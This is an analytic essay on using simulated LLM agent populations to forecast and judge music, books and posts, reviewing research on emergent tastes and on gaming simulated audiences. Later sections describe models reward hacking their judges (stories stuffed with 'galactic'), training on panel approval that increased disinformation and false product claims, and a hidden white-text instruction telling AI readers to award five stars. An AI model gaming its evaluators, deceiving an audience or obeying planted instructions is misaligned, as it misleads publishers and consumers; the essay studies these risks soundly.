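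The comparison favours MIDSim for two reasons. Its agents represented people already known to have taken part, so the simulation began with information about roughly who would be interested. The researchers also set the probability that an agent saw a recent post from someone it followed to 1 on Weibo and RedNote but to 0.055 on Twitter, while the older models mostly kept their default settings. If the researchers chose the Twitter value because it gave the right total, the small error there shows only that the simulation can fit a known outcome. All three datasets also concern one event, whereas a label would want evidence that the same settings can predict the next one.

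MIDSim is more informative about how posts reach users. On Weibo, the simulation did better with only follow feeds and notifications than with only recommendations and search. The reverse was true on RedNote and Twitter, and using all the channels worked best on all three platforms. A recommender that matched posts to users' interests also worked better than one that favoured popular posts or chose at random. Predicting how far a song will spread could therefore require different simulations for different platforms, even if the listeners were the same people.

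### Missing arguments

In an example from MIDSim, the simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and lacked some of the opposition in the real discussion. *LLMs are Introvert* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when replaying three past events on Reddit. The agents' attitudes were further from neutral on average than the real users' and varied less. The agents scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect, on whether each user supported, opposed or was neutral about the subject.

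The researchers then had agents work through the steps of a psychological theory of how people interpret social situations, and gave them a memory guided by emotion. The score rose to 0.75, and the error in the average attitude fell by about half, from 0.108 to 0.052. The error in how much attitudes varied fell only from 0.087 to 0.082. So it seems easier to correct a simulated crowd's average attitude than to make its members disagree as much as real people do.

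Qiang (2025), in *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, had a model write 31 replies to a neutral post, with instructions to stay neutral. A program that classifies emotions rated 26 of them positive, along with nearly all the replies in the next round. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single starting post and the program may have misclassified politeness as enthusiasm. Qiang also reports that the simulated conversations lacked the busy hubs and back-and-forth of real ones on Reddit. But the simulation was 100 separate chains of four users, so it couldn't have produced either.

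This lack of disagreement could make the forecast of a work's spread too high or too low. Agents that like everything may share a dull song too readily. They may also not have the arguments that bring a divisive film to the attention of people who would otherwise never have heard of it.

### Forecasts before release

Statistical models can partly predict how far a post will spread without simulating anyone. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) tested several such models on Twitter. Those based on a post's content accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how far posts spread. Those that combined basic facts about the author with the author's past success accounted for between 42% and 48%, and past success alone did almost as well as all the information combined. More than half of the variation remained unexplained. A current language model may well predict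 more from a post's wording than the 2016 content measures could, but it would have to improve on them greatly to predict spread as well as knowing who posted it does.

An account's past reach can be misleading when the account changes. *The Single-File Test* (2026) tracked posts from one growing account and tried to predict how they would perform in their first 24 hours from information available beforehand. Posts on X averaged 50,188 views, compared with 408 on TikTok and 122 on YouTube Shorts. On X, the account's earlier posts did better than later ones, even though it had fewer followers then. The tempo of the music and the time of posting had no stable effect. The sample was small, but the songs are unlikely to explain why posts on X averaged more than 100 times as many views as those on either other platform.

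Forecasts improve once a post has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) found that speed was the best predictor of how long discussions on Facebook would become. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), language models given the beginning of a cascade performed worse than a specialised model that used its early structure. Both kinds of forecast need data from after release, so they can't help a label decide whether to release a song.

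The company Artificial Societies has sold a tool that simulates a user's LinkedIn audience so that they can test posts before publishing. In Pulsar's *Simulating Audiences with James He of Artificial Societies*, the company's co-founder puts its accuracy at predicting how content performs at 82–83%, compared with 57–67% for the founders themselves. That would be impressive if the posts were hard to tell apart, but it would mean little if many of the comparisons were between a famous author and an obscure one. A forecast based on each author's past reach would be a better baseline than the founders' guesses.

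AIMultiple, an industry analyst firm, controlled for differences between authors by asking AI models which of two LinkedIn posts by the same person had done better. DeepSeek's V3 was right 60% of the time and Claude Opus 4 was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used single models rather than a simulated society, and newer models may do better.

No independent study seems to have used a simulated society to forecast how far a named song, film or book would spread before its release, and then published the result. The accuracy of such forecasts therefore can't be compared with the 42–48% of variation that an author's record helps to explain. A label posting from its own account would do better to estimate audience size from its previous releases. It can't use that record to choose which of two new songs to post, so a simulation would be most useful for that choice,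 if it proved better than guessing.

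## Do populations of agents form tastes of their own?

A record label planning a release for next year needs to know what listeners will want by then. Suppose it runs a simulated society for a simulated year with a varied supply of songs, and by the end the agents mostly share slow ballads. Their conversations may only have revealed a preference for ballads that the language model had from the start, in which case the result would not be good evidence that ballads are coming back.

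An emergent taste is a shared preference that arises from interaction and cannot be predicted from the agents' starting preferences. To test whether the taste for ballads is emergent, the label can vary whether the agents have any contact, which preferences they start with, and which model runs them.

| Explanation | Agents without contact | Different starting points | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
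| The model already favoured ballads | Ballads win | Ballads win | Something else wins |
| The model has a hidden leaning that interaction brings out | No clear winner | Ballads usually win | Something else usually wins |
| The society formed its own taste | No clear winner | The winner differs from run to run | The winner differs from run to run |

(A popularity cascade also gives the results in the last row. To show that taste has changed, the label would have to hide the play counts and check that the agents prefer ballads they have never met before.)

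The evidence below all comes from societies, although in the simplest of them the agents do no more than hand on a text.

### Axelrod's neighbours

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simple model of how local tastes form in 1997. Each agent occupies one square of a grid and has a value for each of several features, such as music, food and clothes. As *Setting the Agenda* (2015) explains, the model assumes that people interact more with those who resemble them, and that interaction makes them more alike. *AxelSMOTE* (2025) gives the rule for two neighbours:

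probability of interacting = number of features on which they agree ÷ number of features

If Ana and Ben agree on two features out of five, they interact with a probability of 0.4 when they meet. If they interact, one copies a value from the other, so they agree on three features and the probability rises to 0.6. If nobody else influences them, they become identical after about five meetings on average. Neighbours who agree on nothing don't interact, so they stay different unless one picks up a shared value from someone else.

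Separate cultures can survive side by side in Axelrod's model. Peres and Fontanari (2009) point out in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* that the model has many such end states, even though every interaction makes two agents more alike. It can also end with everyone alike. According to *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence* (2010), the original model predicts diversity in very small societies and a single culture in larger ones.

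Peres and Fontanari also gave every agent an extra virtual neighbour with fixed tastes, to represent the mass media. This shared broadcaster made the population more diverse, although one would expect it to make people more alike. On very large grids, even extremely rare contact with the broadcaster prevented a single culture from forming.

No value in Axelrod's model is better than any other, and the agents don't prefer any of them. If jazz takes over a region, that happens through chance and copying, so the taste would be emergent. Language models may already prefer some values, so a taste that spreads among them isn't necessarily emergent.

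### Axelrod's model with language models

*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs social simulations. The researchers asked it how cultural interactions between individuals shape a whole society, and it set up 100 language-model agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent had preferences in music, food, fashion, politics and leisure, with five possible values for each. The system ran the simulation three times, for 100 rounds each time.

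Diversity, the number of distinct cultures divided by the number of agents, fell from about 1.0 to about 0.65. The share of neighbouring pairs that agreed on at least three of the five preferences rose from 12% to 50%. Average similarity across the whole population rose only from about 0.20 to 0.24. The share of agents holding the most common value for each preference rose from 20% to between 32% and 37%.

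Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents precisely reproduced Axelrod's pattern of local agreement and global difference, and that the pattern came from the model's reasoning instead of hard-coded rules. The claim about reasoning is too strong, because a rule in the simulation made similar neighbours more likely to interact, and the model generated only the agents' responses to each other.

The results also match Axelrod's less closely than they appear to. A diversity of 0.65 means about 65 cultures among 100 agents, so at least 30 of those cultures have only one member. When Axelrod ran his model on a grid of this size with five features and five values, it typically ended in a single culture. The language-model society may have needed more rounds to reach that point, or its agents may have copied each other less readily than Axelrod's did.

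Whether the agents formed new tastes depends on which values became most common. If the same music led in all three runs, the model was probably biased towards it, whereas different music leading in each run would suggest that the result came from chance and copying. Wang and colleagues report how far the leading values spread but not what they were. They also list tests with other models as future work. A run with Axelrod's simple copying rule would be a good baseline because it would show how much of the fall in diversity requires a language model.

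### Conventions among agents

The clearest evidence that interaction can produce a preference comes from a letter-picking game in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. A program repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games, but its prompt described only one partner and never mentioned a population.

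With all four models tested, the agents came to use the same letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred before their first game. This result belongs in the first row of the table.

In one experiment, agents developed a bias as they played repeated games in which they could choose only Q or M. In their first game, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, and populations went on to favour M. The bias came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back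 to Q only 45% of the time.

Asking each agent once would not have revealed this preference, so it meets the definition of an emergent taste. It still comes from the model, because the favoured letters differed between models. A record label could check that its agents have no initial preference between ballads and dance music and still see a simulated ballad revival that reflects only how one model reacts to disagreement.

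Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a society holds a convention. Once all the agents had agreed on a letter, they added committed agents who always played the other one. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. At the low end, one committed agent was enough in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. A simulated society could therefore greatly overstate or understate the influence a small group of enthusiasts would have among real listeners.

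Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing the known outcome of such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game in which the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked answered that it was facing one opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. The reply is convincing about the bias, since knowing the theory gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. The data leakage objection is stronger against the rerun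 of Axelrod's model, where his famous theory predicts the pattern the researchers found and the AI system named that theory in its report.

The size of the society also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction can amplify a model's bias, create a new one or override an existing preference. Above a certain population size, chance matters so little that a formula can predict the result from the starting conditions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures the majority's influence separately from the model's own bias in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority's influence was about as strong in larger groups as in smaller ones, or stronger, while the model's bias tended to be weaker. A record label simulating a large society should therefore vary the starting mix of tastes,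 because rerunning the same mix may produce the same winner every time and make the forecast look more certain than it is.

Choosing a letter is very different from choosing music. The agents had no reason to want the letter M except that others might choose it, whereas a listener can enjoy a song that nobody else has heard.

### Stories passed from agent to agent

In a transmission chain, each participant receives something from the previous one, changes it and passes it on, as in the game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change in retelling, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026).

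Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts written by people. They told the agents to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then measured whether the texts drifted towards an attractor, a value that chains approach from many different starting points. For each property, such as how positive a text is, they fitted a straight line:

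final value = I + s × starting value

The attractor's position is I ÷ (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.6 and s is 0.2. The attractor is then at 0.75, with a strength of 0.8. After 50 steps, a gloomy story that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.5, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.78. Another 50 steps would bring the gloomy story to 0.7.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this measure. Attraction was strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxic language quickly fell to almost nothing. Texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. Results from a single step could be misleading. When agents took inspiration from the text, Mistral's model at first produced less toxic texts than a small Llama model, but after nine steps the Llama model's texts were much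 less toxic than Mistral's.

The strength measure mainly shows how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, so chains that ended up scattered at random would also get a strength of 1. With two Llama models, the final texts formed two clusters, one more positive than the other, so a single attractor position describes neither well.

Still, this study varied both the starting point and the model, and the results suggest that texts drift towards what each model tends to write. Every agent in a chain is the same model with the same instruction and no memory, so contact between agents adds nothing beyond what one model would do by rewriting its own text 50 times. The agents also never choose between texts, so the experiment doesn't show which ones they like.

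Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, added choice by letting each writer pick a neighbour's story to elaborate on creatively. They placed the writers on a 5 × 5 grid for 25 rounds. One network had only people, another only GPT-4o, and a third an equal mix. All three networks began with a story about John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it indoors.

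The people kept John, the cat and the keys to the end. GPT-4o soon dropped them and wrote about dreams and the cosmos. On a scale where 0 means that all stories use the same words, the diversity of its stories was higher than in the other networks at first but then fell by 0.034. In the mixed network it rose by 0.098 and finished highest. (*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites this study but has the roles reversed, crediting people with the novelty and AI with the continuity.)

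Readers gave GPT-4o's stories an average of 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.48 for stories by people and 2.33 for stories from the mixed network. But they rated stories one at a time, so a story about the cosmos may have seemed original to readers who hadn't read many others like it.

The stories seem to have drifted towards cosmic themes because the model favours them, much as the models in an earlier section kept comparing time to a river. The experiment used only one starting story and one model, so it can't settle whether this is what happened. The simplest check would be to have GPT-4o elaborate on its own story 25 times with no neighbours, then repeat this with stories about a divorce and a football match. If all three stories become cosmic, the network had little to do with the drift.

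Researchers also need to vary the instruction, since asking a model to be creative may itself lead it to write about the cosmos. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tests the effect of instructions in a telephone game with 300 chains. The researchers told some agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible, some as inaccurately as possible, and some merely to pass it on. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes software that lets researchers set the instruction, the network and the agents' personalities separately, as a full test would require.

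### Mixing people and models

Part of the mixed network's diversity may come from pooling two kinds of story, because a collection with both cat stories and space stories is more varied than either kind alone. A larger experiment by the same group suggests that mixing also influences what people write. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, and people in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people who saw only each other's. Combining GPT and Claude in one network also increased diversity somewhat. A simulated society that runs on several models may therefore converge less, though this doesn't make its tastes more human.

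Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues review similar work on pictures in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026). On the website Artbreeder, people remix images with an AI generator. Across 130,882 lines of remixes, users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The pictures drifted towards a few themes. Neither the generator nor the users alone account for this result, because the generator made some images easier to produce and the users chose which ones to build on.

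Models also seem to explore less than people. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had groups guess a hidden word using scores that showed how close each guess was in meaning. According to Youngblood and colleagues, models on their own settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds.

Researchers can also remove the AI agents from a mixed society and see what lasts. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which three AI agents joined the first generation of players of a problem-solving task. The agents used a strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone, and it persisted through four later generations made up entirely of people. A taste that survived in this way would belong to the people, even if it came from the agents. However, people can keep a problem-solving strategy because it works, while a style of music has to last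 for other reasons.

### What fashion has that these runs lack

Human tastes keep changing, while most of these societies settle down. Some of the reasons are easy to name.

People use taste to gain status. A listener may love a band partly because few others know it, and drop it once supermarkets play it. Agents in the letter game are rewarded only for matching, and Axelrod's agents can only become more alike, so neither have a reason to leave a style because it has become popular.

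People also get bored, and someone who has heard the same chorus 200 times may want to hear something else. In the letter game, an agent that has just succeeded repeats its choice about 99% of the time, and a population that has agreed on a letter normally keeps it indefinitely. The story experiment didn't test for boredom in its human networks either, because each person wrote only one story.

A country's taste can change even if no individual's does, because new generations replace old ones. Teenagers often reject their parents' music, and many adults stay loyal to what they heard when young. But agents don't grow up during a run, and new ones would come from the same model with the same training data.

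Outside events, such as a war, a hit film or a cheap new synthesiser, can also change what people want to hear. A closed simulation includes such events only if its builder adds them.

Changes in who is connected to whom can matter over decades. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of four centuries of openings in the board game Go. Variety peaked in the early 1980s, then fell as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. The arrival of superhuman AI caused only a modest, brief disruption. A simulated society whose network stays fixed for 25 or 100 rounds could not show such a shift, and a round doesn't correspond to any set number of months.

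A builder could add boredom by making agents tire of a style after a set number of plays. Fashions would then come and go, but that number would largely determine how fast. Agents that tire after 50 plays would have shorter fashions than agents that tire after 500. The builder would need years of real listening records to choose the number, and the label could look for the ballad revival directly in those records.

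## How can a simulated audience be gamed?

The simulated audiences described so far made mistakes that nobody was trying to exploit. If a publisher lets simulated readers decide which novels to print, authors have a reason to look for those mistakes. A writing model trained on the readers' scores will learn to exploit the mistakes even if nobody intends it. Nearly all the evidence concerns a single model acting as judge, and the rest concerns panels.

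### Picking the highest score

Suppose a record label has 100 songs and releases the one with the highest simulated score. Measure both score and real appeal in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. This means that both follow bell curves and that appeal rises with score along a straight line, with random scatter around it. Then:

expected appeal of the winning song = r × its expected score

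The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the simulation's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with real appeal, the label can expect the top-scoring song's real appeal to be 0.75 standard deviations above average. A simulation with this correlation picks the better of two random songs about 60% of the time, as often as DeepSeek's model picked the more successful of two LinkedIn posts.

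So the label does benefit, but much less than the score suggests. The winner also has about a 22% chance of being less appealing than the average song. The label will be disappointed on average even if the simulation favours no particular kind of song, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

| Songs to choose from | Winner's expected score | Expected appeal if r = 0.3 | Expected appeal if r = 0.6 |
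|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

Doubling the correlation helps slightly more than testing a million songs instead of 100. Being able to test 700,000 variants of a product, which Horton sees as an advantage of simulation, is therefore less useful than it sounds unless the simulation is accurate.

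Training a model against an imperfect score seems to give similar returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large language model stand in for people and choose between pairs of answers. They used up to 300,000 of its choices to train small reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimised answers against these. They also proved an upper limit on the real gain, assuming that real appeal follows a bell curve:

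largest expected gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of real appeal, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was used earlier to compare songs' market shares but now measures how far optimisation has moved the writing model's output from where it started.

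If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations and a million limit it to 5.4. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. Training that pushes K beyond the second term can't raise the limit further, so a developer with few comparisons should stop early. The experiments fitted this pattern closely, but they used requests on subjects such as code and mathematics and involved no people, so the exact figures may not hold for songs.

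### Why training is riskier

The example of the 100 songs assumes that the correlation stays the same however high the scores go, so choosing from more songs never hurts. Training breaks this assumption. Suppose simulated listeners prefer lyrics that name a real place, and that among existing songs such lyrics tend to be better written. A songwriting model trained on the listeners' scores may learn to name a town in every line. The label measured the correlation r on songs that name one or two towns, so it can't rely on that value for a song that names forty.

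Selection can't easily go that far. Choosing the best of 100 drafts gives a K of about 3.6, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion drafts. A developer who trains the model can reach 20 simply by continuing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes what then happens to real quality, again with a large model in place of human judges:

real quality = d × (α − β × log d), where d = √K

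The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, real quality peaks when d reaches 2.7 and returns to its starting level at 7.4, after which the trained model is worse than the untrained one. Training and selection gave similar real quality when they reached the same score, so training seems dangerous mostly because of how high it can push the score.

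*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) shows what over-optimisation does to fiction. Its reward model came from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which trained such models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. These models agreed with readers on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fein and colleagues also tested them on stories written by language models, where they again matched people's preferences.

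Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen model for 200 steps to write stories that this reward model would score highly. In each step, it wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the Qwen model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 at the end of training. By then, almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from also rose, from 1% to 59%.

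The benchmark is a substitute for human readers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But a writer that puts "galactic" in every story is clearly writing badly, whatever the benchmark shows. The reward model had passed its tests because none of the test stories had been optimised to get a high score from it.

Retraining the judge on examples of its mistakes may not be enough to prevent gaming. In a second task, Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The researchers collected examples of this and other habits, added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000, and retrained it. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a counsellor model with the new version,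 quality again rose and then fell, and the model exploited mostly different weaknesses.

Agents that run on the same model probably share many errors, so even a panel of 1,000 may have only a few weaknesses to exploit. Varied personas might still make the panel harder to game than a single reward model, since a trick that works on a simulated retiree might fail on a simulated student.

Other researchers have trained or steered generators with model judges:

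- **Creative writing.** *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on another model's yes-or-no verdicts and reports that 92.4% to 96.6% of its outputs were excellent, depending on the measure.
- **Music.** *TuneJury* (2026) trained a reward model on about 17,500 human comparisons of generated music and used it to improve music generators in three ways.
- **Advertising.** *Interactor* (2026) trained a model to write advertising descriptions using model judges and a predicted click rate. *RELATE* (2026) used predicted conversions, meaning the chance that someone who sees the advertisement goes on to do what the advertiser wants. It notes that models often overuse a few high-scoring phrases during training.

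*TuneJury* measures its reported improvements with its own score. Over-optimisation would also raise that score, so only listeners or an independent measure can show whether the music got better. A high rate of excellence needs the same kind of check.

### Moloch's Bargain

A false claim in an advertisement may be harder to spot than a repetitive story. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated panel. They use the title to mean competitive success achieved by sacrificing safe and honest behaviour.

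The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each of these three tasks had 1,024 training items and 1,024 separate test items. The models' instructions were to be persuasive but stay true to the source.

For each training item, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 personas, all film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona wrote down its thoughts about both messages and chose one without seeing the others' choices.

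El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the panel. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains only on the message that most personas chose, together with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

loss from choices = −average of log P(winning message, given the source)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the text, so lowering the loss makes similar messages more likely. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each persona thought:

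loss from text feedback = loss from choices − λ × average of the sum over 20 personas of log P(persona's thoughts, given the source and both messages)

The weight λ was 1. The aim was to teach the model why a message won, since a winning pitch may contain a bad sentence and a losing pitch may contain a good idea.

After training, each model competed against its untrained version before the same panel, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for unfair or deceptive sales practices, and the campaign statements and posts for disinformation, defined as any number that was not in the source.

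| Task and model | Wins after rejection fine-tuning | Wins after text feedback | Flagged before training | Flagged after rejection fine-tuning | Flagged after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
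| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

(The flagged messages are misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.)

The largest increase was in Qwen's posts, where disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.66% before training to 4.79% after, or from roughly 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. A trained model also advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell while its win rate with the panel rose.

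Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more successful, and the number containing misrepresentation rose only from about 9 to 13 or 15.

The abstract that El and Zou published with the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 makes the trade-off look neater than it is, because it pairs gains and harms from different trained models. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. The election figures pair a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from one trained model. The "sales" are choices by simulated customers, and the 6.3% means 6.3 percentage points above an even split.

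Some of the changes may also be due to chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second panel of personas, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models wrote without any audience, so their results should have been the same in both experiments. But GPT-4o flagged disinformation in 1.66% of untrained Qwen's posts in one and 2.70% in the other, and in 7.78% and 5.86% of untrained Llama's. The difference for Llama is nearly as large as the fall in its disinformation after training. Qwen's rise to 4.79% is less likely to be chance, because text feedback led to the same rate with the second panel. With that panel, misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, while disinformation in campaign statements didn't change.

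The measurements were automated, and the researchers checked only 20 examples of each kind by hand. That is too few to show how often GPT-4o flags a pitch wrongly, which matters because it flags only one to three in every hundred. The disinformation test also misses any lie that doesn't contain a number.

El and Zou tested one trained model on people. Thirty-eight participants read pairs of pitches for 49 products and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that training on a simulated panel can make advertising more appealing, although the choices were not fully independent because the same people and products recurred. Nobody bought anything, so the survey measured only stated preferences. Neither the survey nor the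 simulation covered what happens after a purchase, when a customer might return a case that turned out not to be silicone.

The result also doesn't show that lying made the pitches successful. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches. Even if those had won every contest instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, which actually rose by 5.9. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing, so an advertiser might be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the benefit.

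### Known biases of model judges

A writer can raise a score without improving the work if the judge has a consistent bias. The best-known example is a preference for longer text. Baldo and colleagues found that their over-optimised models wrote longer responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested an obvious remedy, correcting for length during training, on methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The correction didn't relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse, possibly because a model that loses one easy shortcut learns the next easiest.

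Model judges may also prefer machine-written text, as one did in the comparison of stories described earlier. El and Zou suggest that their simulated audience may prefer text in its own style, which a model could learn from the audience's written thoughts. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the text and played the audience of film characters, text feedback worked less well than rejection fine-tuning. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the writer already had the audience's style.

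AI music judges can favor some genres over others. The reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher scores for musicality than electronic or experimental music. Its accuracy in comparing pairs of tracks was still near average for the lower-scoring genres, so the bias should matter little to a label choosing between two electronic tracks. But training a generator on the raw score would reward it for avoiding electronic music.

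Flattery might work too, given how agreeable the agents in Park and colleagues' town were. A novel could open with a note praising its readers' good taste. The publisher can easily test for this by showing the same agents the novel with and without the note, and can test for a bias toward length by adding a chapter in which nothing happens. These tests double the number of model calls, and the publisher will find only the biases that somebody thought to look for.

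### Defences during training

A developer can combine several judges so that a trick has to work on all of them. *SCORE* (2025) studies AI-generated audio, using one model to judge production quality and another to judge how well the sound fits its description. Selecting the samples with the best production quality lowered an independent measure of fit below its level without any selection. Selecting on both scores together raised both by more than 10%. This takes more computation because every judge has to assess every sample, and it helps much less if the judges make the same errors.

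Baldo and colleagues add penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for suspicious habits in those that scored well. If it finds a new one, it writes a penalty for it, and a smaller model then checks all later outputs for that habit. The program subtracts 0.5 from the score for each penalty that applies:

reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

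With penalties, the story writer reached 62.1 on the benchmark and ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. The reward model scored it lower than the unpenalised writer, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse writer. The method takes a lot of compute because it runs a second model on every output. It also can't stop a habit before it appears. Replies starting with "Okay" spread as fast as before until the penalty for them took effect.

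*RELATE* uses a simpler penalty, which lowers an advertisement's reward for each overused phrase it contains. The penalty needs no second judge, but it also applies to phrases that appear often because customers respond to them.

Another defence is to reward works that resemble human ones. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to accompany a melody with chords, combining a reward for fitting the melody, a set of musical rules, and a realism reward from a second model. When the researchers removed the rules, the accompaniment model gamed the remaining rewards. When they doubled the weight on realism, its chords fitted the melody less well and became slightly less varied. A record label using this defence would also give lower realism scores to songs that sound like nothing before them.

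Limiting K, the model's distance from its starting point, is the standard precaution, but its benefit is limited. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a penalty on K let the model reach a higher score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in real quality. The developer still has to decide when to stop training. Showing a sample of works to people every few dozen steps would help, but would bring back some of the expense the simulation was meant to avoid.

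Training a simulated audience on records of real behaviour can make it harder to game. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) does this with a simulated advertising user, which gets a reward of 1 when it predicts what a person did and 0 when it doesn't. Few people outside the platform have such records, and the records cover only advertisements that the platform showed. The simulated user also gets a reward for the quality of its reasoning, which another language model judges, so its training can be gamed too.

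A model's owner can defend against gaming by refusing to fine-tune the model on certain data. El and Zou report that OpenAI's service rejected their election data for fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini but accepted their sales and social media data. This defence doesn't stop anyone who uses an open model, as El and Zou did for their main experiments.

### Producers who cheat on purpose

If the publisher announces that simulated readers will screen all submitted manuscripts, an author could add an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI reader to award five stars. The model receives the author's text and the publisher's instructions in the same prompt, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

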